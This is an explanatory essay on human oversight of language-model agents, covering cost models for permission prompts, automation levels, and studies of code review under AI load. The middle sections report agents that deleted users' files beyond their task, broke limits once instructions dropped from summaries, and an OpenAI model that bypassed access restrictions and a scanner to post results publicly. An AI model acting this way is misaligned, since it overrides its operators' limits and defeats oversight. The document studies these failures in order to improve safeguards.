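# Human-in-the-loop and adaptive autonomy for language-model agents

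## When an agent should act and when it should ask

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model chooses and carries out successive actions towards a goal. The user states a task, such as repairing a failing test or clearing out a mailbox. The program passes the task to the model with a description of the available tools, such as a command line, a file editor, a web browser or an email account. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program executes the request and adds the result (a file's contents, an error message, a web page) to the model's next input. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of a tool request, or when the program reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

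Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which usually does no damage until somebody acts on it, an agent's wrong tool request can delete a file as soon as the surrounding program runs it. Designers therefore put many of their checks in that program.

A human can step in before, during or after an agent's run. Before the run, the user writes instructions, sets the *authorised scope* (the actions and resources the user permits for the task, which may not include everything that would help complete it) and perhaps reads through a plan. During the run, the user can interrupt the agent, or the program can hold back a proposed action and display a *permission prompt*, a request that a human approve or refuse that one action before it runs. Afterwards, the user can review what the agent changed. The human has different information at each point. Someone writing instructions knows the goal but cannot foresee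 what the agent will encounter. Someone answering a prompt sees the exact command, but often little of the history that led to it. A reviewer sees the whole result, but it may be too late to do anything about it.

*Human-in-the-loop* means an arrangement in which the agent cannot proceed past certain points until a human responds. *Human-on-the-loop* means that the agent proceeds by default while a human watches and may intervene. The practical test is what happens when the human goes to lunch: with a human in the loop the agent stops at the next checkpoint and waits, and with a human on the loop it carries on. (Writers on autonomous weapons draw the same line, between a weapon that needs a human to start the attack and one whose attack a human may abort. In machine learning "human in the loop" often means something else, namely people who help to build a model by labelling its data.)

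The same agent may be allowed to read files freely while a human watches, but need approval before it deletes any. *Adaptive autonomy* means changing how independently an agent may act based on the action, the context, the agent's confidence or its record. *Escalation* means that the agent, or an automated check on it, passes a decision to a human.

### The price of a question

Every escalation uses up some of the time that the agent was meant to save. To see when it is worth it, let $p$ be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, $L$ the loss if a harmful action runs, $d$ the chance that the human catches the harm and refuses, and $c$ the cost of interrupting. Acting without asking carries an expected loss of $pL$. Asking costs $c$ for certain and still leaves the harm that the human misses, $p(1-d)L$. So asking pays when

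$$c + p(1-d)L < pL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p\,d\,L > c.$$

Suppose an agent is about to run a command that deletes old records from a customer database. Suppose also that one such command in a thousand is harmful ($p = 0.001$), that a harmful one costs the company 10,000 dollars, and that asking a human first costs 2 dollars of their time. If the human catches every harmful command ($d = 1$), asking prevents 10 dollars of expected loss, so it is clearly worth the 2 dollars. If the human catches only one in ten ($d = 0.1$), asking prevents 1 dollar of expected loss, so it is not. The command is equally risky in both cases, and only the human's detection rate differs. Asking breaks even at $d = 0.2$.

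In the second result, where $d = 0.1$, acting without asking costs 10 dollars in expectation and asking costs 11, but that doesn't make the command safe to run. Both choices are bad, and the obvious third option is to make the action reversible. Suppose the program takes a snapshot of the database before each such command, which costs 50 cents, and that restoring the snapshot after a mistake costs 200 dollars in all. The expected cost falls to 0.50 + 0.001 × 200 = 0.70 dollars, which is less than the 2 dollars it costs to ask even a perfect reviewer. There is also no longer a reason to ask, because with only 200 dollars at stake, no reviewer can prevent more than 20 cents of expected loss.

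A snapshot helps only if somebody notices the missing records while it still exists. This is often easier than predicting the loss from the text of a command. But snapshots can't undo a payment, a password leak or a sent email. For those, the designer has to look for a smaller action (a draft instead of a sent message, a test copy instead of the live system) or forbid the action outright.

The rule is crude. Humans also refuse harmless actions, and the resulting losses should be added to $c$. An interruption can also last far longer than the seconds it takes to read a prompt, since an agent that asks at midnight may sit idle until morning. The rule also treats requests as independent, but a reviewer who has approved fifty harmless requests may well read the next one less closely, so each prompt may lower $d$ for later ones. Because $d$ refers only to harmful actions, a reviewer who answers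 999 requests in a thousand correctly may still have a $d$ of zero, if the one mistake was approving the only harmful action. Researchers have begun to measure $d$ directly in people who approve agents' actions.

### Act, ask or hold back

Weighing a question against an action is an older idea than the language model. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked it out at Microsoft Research for LookOut, a program that examined the email a user had just opened and offered to schedule the meeting it mentioned. A classifier, initially trained on roughly 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Horvitz then put a utility on each of four outcomes: the program acts or does nothing, and the user did or did not want it to act. Call $R$ the utility that an unwanted action destroys, compared with leaving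 the user alone, and $B$ the utility that a wanted action adds, compared with doing nothing. Acting is better than doing nothing once the probability that the user wants help exceeds

$$\frac{R}{R+B}.$$

The threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is deep in another task, so $R$ rises and the program needs more confidence before it acts. Withholding wanted help does more damage when the user is in a hurry, so $B$ rises and the threshold drops.

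Horvitz next added the option of asking. An unneeded question typically annoys users less than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action is typically worse than just taking it. This replaced the single threshold with two, so LookOut did nothing when the probability that the user wanted the action was low, asked when it was middling, and acted when it was high. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz also included a version of the third option. If LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user, on the principle that doing less, but correctly, spares users the work of undoing mistakes.

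There is no $d$ in this scheme, and for LookOut there hardly needed to be. Users know whether they want a meeting in their calendar, so their answer settles the matter. An agent's permission prompt often asks about something else, namely what a command will do, and the user may have no better idea than the agent. To see how much difference this makes, go back to the invented database and add that a harmless run of the command is worth $v$ = 20 dollars. Asking is then the best of the three choices only when

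$$\frac{c}{dL} < p < \frac{v-c}{v+(1-d)L}.$$

The range of danger in which the agent should ask exists only to the extent that the human's answer carries information. With a perfect reviewer, it runs from $p = 0.0002$ to $p = 0.9$. With $d = 0.1$, it vanishes because the upper limit falls just below the lower limit of 0.002. The agent should then run the command if the danger is below about 0.002 and leave it alone if the danger is higher, but it should never ask this reviewer.

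### Levels of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and computers well before language-model agents, mostly in places where a person could not easily go. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, including "supervisory control", in which a human gives orders and checks progress while a computer controls the moment-to-moment movement. The report is now best known for its scale of ten levels of automation, which runs from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing it without consulting anyone. At the fifth level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the sixth it acts unless the human stops it in time. This is very nearly the current distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

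According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book on the subject, Sheridan and Verplank meant this scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and critics then complained that its levels didn't guide designers, though they were never meant to. People who define autonomy levels for language-model agents face the same problem.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different level. This suits agents rather well, because a coding agent might search a whole repository and propose a change unsupervised but still need approval to deploy it. A single autonomy rating would hide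 these differences. Designers who use the model judge each option mainly by how it affects people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills, and secondarily by the automation's reliability and the risk of its actions. Parasuraman and his colleagues put the effects on people first because they observed that automation changes what humans do and does not merely replace them.

A fixed level can't adjust when circumstances change partway through a job. Work on adaptive automation tried to fix this by shifting control between human and machine over time. Kaber and Endsley (2004) describe it as a way to manage the operator's workload, and they noted that nobody had yet systematically studied which levels such a system should switch between. By 2013, when Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues recounted the field's history in *Human-automation interaction research*, its concerns included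 classifying the operator's functional state. In terms of the rule above, these researchers mostly adapted to $c$ and $d$, the condition of the human, while much of the work on language-model agents adapts to $p$ and $L$.

Roboticists studied similar questions, often under the name of adjustable autonomy. In collaborative control, an approach from the late 1990s, a remotely operated vehicle consulted its operator as an expert, sending questions like "Path blocked! Continue left or right?" If no answer came, the vehicle continued with its original plan. By the lunch test, this is a human on the loop rather than in it, because the vehicle asks but doesn't need an answer to proceed. The default when nobody replies is easy to overlook in a description of a system, but it can matter more than how often the system asks.

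### The operator who rarely acts

All of these schemes need a human who can step in competently. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation tends to leave people unable to do so. It focuses on process plants, with examples from flight decks. The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

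Skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent months watching a plant run itself may have become an inexperienced one by the time they must take over, when the plant is misbehaving and needs more skill than usual. An operator who must step in suddenly also has to make decisions with minimal information about the plant's current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

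If the computer does the job because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, then even in principle the person cannot check its decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*, also from 1983, described the resulting jobs as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

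Bainbridge's argument still holds up, at least for ordinary computing. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed published and reported cases and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. Such cases cannot show how widespread the problems are, however. A blog essay, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies the argument by analogy to AI agents that do office work while a human operator monitors them, though the analogy fits better in some places than in others.

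The half-hour limit on attention applies to a human on the loop, who watches a log scroll past. It applies much less to permission prompts, which work like the automatic alarms that Bainbridge recommended for this problem, though alarms leave open who notices when one fails to sound. The loss of fine manual control has no close counterpart in approving shell commands. Time pressure also differs. A pilot has to keep an aircraft flying while working out what is wrong with it, but many agents can stop and wait. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and thought that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

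The missing knowledge of the current state does carry over. A user who returns to a paused agent after an hour sees one command from a long sequence and has to reconstruct the rest to give a useful answer. The user can do this, but it takes time, so a higher $d$ comes with a higher $c$. In the invented example, a reviewer who spent ten minutes reading up on the database might well catch every harmful command. But if those ten minutes cost 15 dollars, asking would again cost more than the 10 dollars of expected loss it could prevent.

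## Agents that acted beyond what they were authorised to do

The customer database is imaginary, but agents have done real damage of this kind. They have wiped whole drives, emptied home directories and leaked passwords to attackers. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to users' files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for the setting in which an agent runs every command without asking.)

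The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Of the reports, 205 are issues filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. Zhong and colleagues dropped duplicates and any case where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels. By their count, 158 reports, a little over half, describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and 83 describe flaws that nobody has yet shown to cause harm.

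A report can have several causes, so the counts overlap:

| Where the fault lay | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), obeying an attacker's planted instructions (21) |
| The program around the model | 218 | Safeguards that failed (147), fixed rules that did not suit the task (130) |
| The user's review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), prompts that did not reveal the effect (31) |

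Only some of the model's wrong actions strictly exceed what it was authorised to do. In 50 reports, the agent was doing the right task but went beyond it. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Another 27 reports involve technical mistakes. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats "~" as shorthand for that directory. The program's safeguards often missed such commands because they checked a command's wording, which doesn't reliably show what it will do.

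In 80 of the 105 reports that involve user review, the program approved actions automatically. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of prompts that a session can generate, which lead to approval fatigue, a decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate. In 31 reports, the prompt displayed a command but not its consequences. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In such cases $d$, the chance that the human catches a harmful action, is low even if they read the prompt carefully.

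These reports can't be used to estimate how often agents damage files, because millions of people use these products and nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but the difference could come from the number of users or from where they complain. Percentages within the collection are also hard to interpret. In 83% of the reports that make clear when the user discovered the harm, the user noticed it immediately. But users who never notice that a file is gone don't report it, so this figure would be high almost regardless of what agents did.

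The collection is even less use for estimating $d$. Suppose reviewers refuse nine harmful commands for every one they approve. Or suppose they refuse none. Both groups would produce the same kind of complaint, about a command that somebody approved, because a refused command deletes nothing and gives nobody a reason to post. So the 105 reports establish that review can fail in these ways, but they can't tell a designer whether review is worth having. (Anthropic's log of overeager actions by its agents, which comes up later with Claude Code's auto mode, is also a list of failures.)

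Zhong and colleagues built a remedy similar to the snapshot in the database example. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, takes a snapshot after each command, and shows the agent which files changed. They tested it on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had a hidden destructive side effect. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour and left the user to catch it in the final review. For example, it remarked that a deployment script had deleted the source folder, then carried on.

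The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion easier to spot than in a real repository. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS cut user interactions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task without lowering the success rate. The test software approved every request, so this result measures how often the user had to respond, not how well. YoloFS still asks before sensitive reads, which it can't undo.

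### Keeping the goal and losing the limit

In 28 of the 290 reports, the user's instructions dropped out of the agent's input partway through the job. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the program running it replaces older history with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent continues working without it.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately reproduced this behaviour in *The Missing Boundary*. At Tencent's Zhuque Lab, they ran five models as agents on simulated jobs in 16 domains, from sorting a mailbox to handling a failed software release. Each job had limits, such as waiting for a named person's approval. A run counted as "loss of control" only if the agent took an unauthorised action that changed something in the simulated world. Considering such an action, or attempting one that the system blocked,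 did not count.

The main study has a factorial design, meaning that the researchers switched several factors on and off in every combination, so that they could see whether the effect of one depends on the others. They used three factors. *Pressure* adds urgency, such as a release deadline. *Degradation* replaces the history, after a fixed turn, with a summary that keeps the objective and the progress but omits the prohibitions. *Opportunity* makes a forbidden action available once the agent has done the permitted steps. That makes eight combinations, which five models ran five times each in six domains, for 1,200 runs. Averaged over pressure, the rates of loss of control were:

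| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits visible to the agent | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits omitted from the summary | 0% | 55% |

The two zeros in this table contribute to the interaction that Ying and colleagues emphasise, but they are true by construction, because an agent cannot take a forbidden action when none is available. The informative comparison is in the right-hand column, where the rate was 9.3% with the limits stated and 55% with them omitted. Pressure had a much smaller effect. With the limits omitted and a forbidden action available, it raised the rate from 49% to 61%, though the rate fell slightly for one of the five models.

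The 9.3% represents 28 runs out of 300 in which an agent broke a visible limit. The published counts show that all 28 came from one domain, in which the agent had to recover a missing file using only its own lab's resources. That domain had 78 violations in total. At most 50 of them could have come from runs that omitted the limits and made a forbidden action available, because each domain had only 50 such runs. At least 28 must therefore have happened with the limits visible, and 28 is the total for all six domains. Agents broke visible limits in 28 of the 50 runs in this domain and in none of the 250 runs in the other five.

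A second study tested agents in ten new domains with all three factors present. Agents exceeded their authority in 62% of 250 runs, ranging from 30% for one model to 92% for another. Ying and colleagues then repeated the same ten jobs with the same models, pressure, tools and forbidden actions, but left the original instructions in place throughout. Agents exceeded their authority in none of these 250 runs.

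This pair differs in two respects, since restoring the instructions also meant not summarising the history. A final comparison in four of the ten domains separated them. With the full history, agents never exceeded their authority. With a summary that kept the limits, they never did either. With a summary that dropped the limits, they did so in 87% of runs. Summarising was harmless, then, and losing the limits was not. (The 87% is no guide to agents in general, because these were the four domains where agents had already failed most often.)

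In one of the four cases, the operator tells the agent to inspect a failed deployment and plan a rollback, but not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a trial run fails. When the trial run fails, an agent whose summary includes the prohibition asks the release owner for a decision, while an agent whose summary omits it rolls back the live system.

The summary changed the second agent's goal as well as removing its limits, whereas Ying and colleagues say, roughly, that the agent kept its goal and lost only its limits. The operator asked for a plan, but the summary gave the objective as recovering the service, and a rollback is a sensible step towards that. In another of their examples, about abusive accounts, the summary similarly turned "prepare a recommendation" into containing the abuse. Both versions of the rollback summary state the broader objective, so the test still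 shows that keeping the prohibition was enough to stop the agent. It doesn't show how agents would behave if a summary dropped the prohibition but described the task accurately. I would expect fewer violations, but nobody has run that version.

Summaries of an agent's progress also lose limits more easily than goals. Every step of progress refers back to the goal, so a summary almost has to mention it, but a prohibition that the agent has obeyed so far leaves no trace in the record of what it did. Many of the limits in these jobs were orders to consult a human, so losing them removed the human too. No human was ever really in the loop, because the forbidden tool worked whether or not the release owner replied, and only an instruction in the agent's input required it to wait. A permission prompt that the surrounding program enforces doesn't depend on the agent remembering the instruction.

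### A model that kept trying

Ying and colleagues wrote summaries that left out the limits, so their experiment can't show how often limits get lost in ordinary use, or how often agents exceed limits that are still there. Companies that run agents internally are better placed to find out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened during the company's limited, monitored internal use of a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods.

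One test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI instructed the model to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's own instructions are to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model did so after spending an hour finding a way past restrictions that should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and a series of later record entries cite it.

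On another task the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, it worked around the scanner and said so in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions is not enough, because each step in a sequence can look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, because it had found that its models got worse at this as runs grew longer. This finding fits well with the Tencent experiment, although OpenAI does not say that the model had forgotten the instruction about Slack. The model may have had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue.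 The user therefore judges sessions that the monitor has flagged as suspicious, instead of approving individual steps.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and reports seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. These results are encouraging but hard to weigh, because OpenAI gives no counts or false-alarm rate and graded the severity itself. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. It did no harm only because it timed out, so the low-severity rating reflects the outcome more than the risk.

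On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also fell short in how it told users what work it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, without naming them. OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. These articles draw heavily on a single Wall Street Journal report, so they do little to corroborate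 it.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said the model showed less "laziness", meaning that it gave up less readily on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. The July episode shows this trade-off. The earlier models' tendency to give up had been an unintended safeguard, and a developer who trains it away needs to replace it.

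Mint also reports a separate incident with a different model. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

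### The case against full autonomy

Well before these events, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk to people rises as users cede control. An inaccurate model that only selects a tool may select the wrong one. If it runs many steps, each error carries into the next. If it can write and run any code, nothing limits the result, and it may be able to override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They drew up a list of values from earlier research, product marketing, industry surveys and news, then considered how autonomy affects each. The paper describes kinds of harm but does not measure how often they occur.

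They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Ordinary coding agents routinely write and execute code, so whether the ban covers them depends on whether something outside the model constrains them. In many of the 290 reports, it is hard to say that any effective constraint existed.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, make the weaker claim that full autonomy is premature. They write the utility of an agent system as

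$$U = V \cdot S - C_h - C_e,$$

where $V$ is the value of a completed task, $S$ the success rate, $C_h$ the cost of human involvement and $C_e$ the cost of errors. The right amount of human involvement is whatever maximises $U$. They accept that people are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong, and answer that present agents make errors costly enough to justify the expense, at least if designers save the human for critical decisions. They also expect the best amount of involvement to fall as AI improves. Nothing in the formula rules out that it reaches zero.

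I think the best reply to both papers is that human involvement differs from human control. A user who approves everything contributes to $C_h$ but not to $C_e$, and a user who gets too many prompts may turn the prompts off. YoloFS let the agent do more without asking and left less damage. Keeping humans involved is poor advice on its own if adding human steps can make a system less safe.

This reply is effective against anyone who measures safety by the number of approvals. It is much weaker against the core of Mitchell and colleagues' position, because in YoloFS the agent can't accept its own changes or alter its own permissions. The agent has more freedom because it can't remove the constraint, and Mitchell and colleagues could reasonably call that semi-autonomous.

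Better models may not need less supervision. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily but was worse at staying within its authority. Suppose a completed task is worth 100 dollars and an unauthorised action costs 5,000. An older model that succeeds 80% of the time and exceeds its authority once in 1,000 runs is worth 80 − 5 = 75 dollars per run without review. A newer, more persistent model that succeeds 90% of the time but exceeds its authority once in 200 runs is worth 90 − 25 = 65. A reviewer who costs 4 dollars per run and catches half of the unauthorised actions would save 2.50 dollars per run with the older model and 12.50 with the newer one. The reviewer is therefore worth the cost only for the newer model, which would then be worth 73.50 dollars per run, still less than the older model without review.

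## Human review of code written by agents

A reviewer is available at 4 dollars per run only while reviewers have time to spare. Once agents multiply the number of runs, a company must either find more reviewers or give each run less human attention. Software companies have good records of how they handle this, because long before agents arrived, programmers were checking each other's work in systems that log every step. A programmer bundles changes into a *pull request*, a proposal to add them to the shared code. Colleagues comment on it, ask for changes or approve it, and somebody then merges it. When an agent writes the code, this review comes after its run, whereas a permission prompt covers a single action during the run.

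### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

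AI probably caused only part of this increase. The developers chose when to start using the tools, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 usage levels. Two stricter methods, which measure a single average effect of adoption, give gains of 14% to 18%, neither significant at the 5% level.

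The company had also grown, so its total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load per reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. Humans commented on 39% of pull requests before and 21% after, while the share they approved without commenting stayed at about half.

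Reviewers did more work after the change, although they commented on a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 after it. Humans commented on 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the later 310. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Human review did not stop the company from reaching its target, because the company let code through with less review.

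Reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier one, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results provide little evidence about slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, or about defects that nobody has noticed yet.

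The decline in human review looks milder in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research and development repositories from 224 organisations. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few prolific people rather than a general habit of reviewing AI-written code less.

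### From written code to released software

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to release, when the software is packaged and given its own version number. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises live, and agents that work alone.

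| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, thus rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as review, coordination and design. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor $A$ and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

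$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the percentage by which the next stage grows when the previous one grows by 1%, and $\sigma$ measures how easily extra material can substitute for human effort. They estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which makes $\rho = -3$. If $\theta = 0.5$, for example, an agent that doubles the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and one that produces an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

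The study can't establish that human reviewers are the bottleneck. Its model assumes that AI output is worthless until a human reviews it, unless automation is complete, and it estimates $\sigma$ from the same shrinking gains that $\sigma$ is supposed to explain. After lines of code, the largest drop in the table is between pull requests and projects, but a developer who does twice as much work on one project still counts as working on one project. Similarly, a team that publishes a release every month will publish twelve a year however much it puts into each. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in several app stores but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months, and faster code review would not obviously increase that use.

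The company study has a different problem. The target, the tools, the workforce and the automated reviewers all changed within the same two years at one company. Neither study isolated the effect of review, which would require giving comparable teams the same agents and varying only their reviewing time. Review is a plausible bottleneck in both, and He and colleagues show directly that it came under strain, but it is still unknown how much more software a company would release with twice as many reviewers.

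### Reviewers who approve more as they go on

Reviewers might look less closely because they have too much to read, or because the last fifty pull requests were fine. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such explanations by following individual reviewers over time. They used a collection of pull requests that coding agents had submitted to public GitHub repositories during seven months of 2025, and studied the 11,429 reviews written by the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten.

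Yu and colleagues ordered the reviews by the reviewer's experience with agents' code at the time, then divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The approval rates look low because most of the other reviews contained comments without a verdict. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' early periods to 13.5 hours in their later ones.

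The 14.5-point figure comes from comparing the two ends of the record. When Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's record into an early and a late half, approval rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This smaller figure is safer because it uses all the reviews and compares reviewers with themselves. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

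Rising approval could mean that reviewers became careless or that agents wrote better code. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from experience and the date. Experience had a positive coefficient for 65% of them and the date for only 46%, which suggests that something about the reviewers changed and not just the agents. But a reviewer's experience increases with the date, and the median reviewer in the study had written only 17 reviews, so there was little data to separate the two effects.

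Later pull requests were not noticeably smaller, so a drop in size does not explain the rise in approval. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty. A maintainer who has worked with an agent for months may also have learned which tasks to give it and how to describe them, which would raise approval for a good reason without making the changes smaller.

Another possibility is that reviewers were becoming more lenient about all code. To check this, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same repositories. Approval of the agents' work rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human work fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The July figure for human work is based on too little data to be reliable. These trends are decent evidence against general leniency, but they compare whole groups rather than tracking individual reviewers,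 because only 26 reviewers of agents' work had enough reviews in both the earlier and the later period. The same trends would also appear if the agents' code had improved.

They also looked at 108 people who had reviewed more than one agent. Approval among these reviewers rose by between 8.7 and 9.8 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex. A fourth agent, Cursor, had too few reviewers to be informative. The similar rises suggest that the reviewers changed, because an improvement in a single product should have raised approval mainly for that product. However, developers updated all four agents during 2025, so the agents could have improved together. The rises were also much less similar in the larger sample, at 9.1 points for Copilot and 1.8 for Codex, and only Copilot's was clearly distinguishable from zero.

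The remaining explanations are workload, justified trust, and habituation, in which people inspect less simply because earlier inspections went well. Longer waits had almost no relation to approval. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, probably under a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a rank correlation of −0.556). They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

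This is the weakest step in the argument. The number of comments depends on how hard a reviewer looks but also on how much there is to find, so even a careful reviewer will have less to say about better code. Part of the correlation may also come from the types of review being counted. Reviews without a verdict exist to make comments, so replacing some of them with approvals would tend to raise approval and lower the comment count.

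Approval rates can rise because the agent's code has improved or because reviewers are missing more defects. Suppose 72 of an agent's first 100 pull requests need more work, and a perfect reviewer approves the other 28. If the agent improves so that only 58 in 100 need more work, the same reviewer will approve 42. If the agent doesn't improve but the reviewer gets careless, the reviewer may also approve 42, of which 14 are mistakes. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which approved changes were defective. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality.

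### Waiting for a reviewer and reading the code

The 13.5 hours in that study run from when the pull request opens to when the review arrives, and most of that time isn't spent reading. The request might wait in a queue for thirteen hours and then take half an hour or less to review. He and colleagues split the time at the first human review. In their company, AI-written pull requests waited about 15% longer for that review than comparable ones, then took about 20% longer to merge after it. The second period includes time when the reviewer is waiting for the author, so it doesn't measure reading time either.

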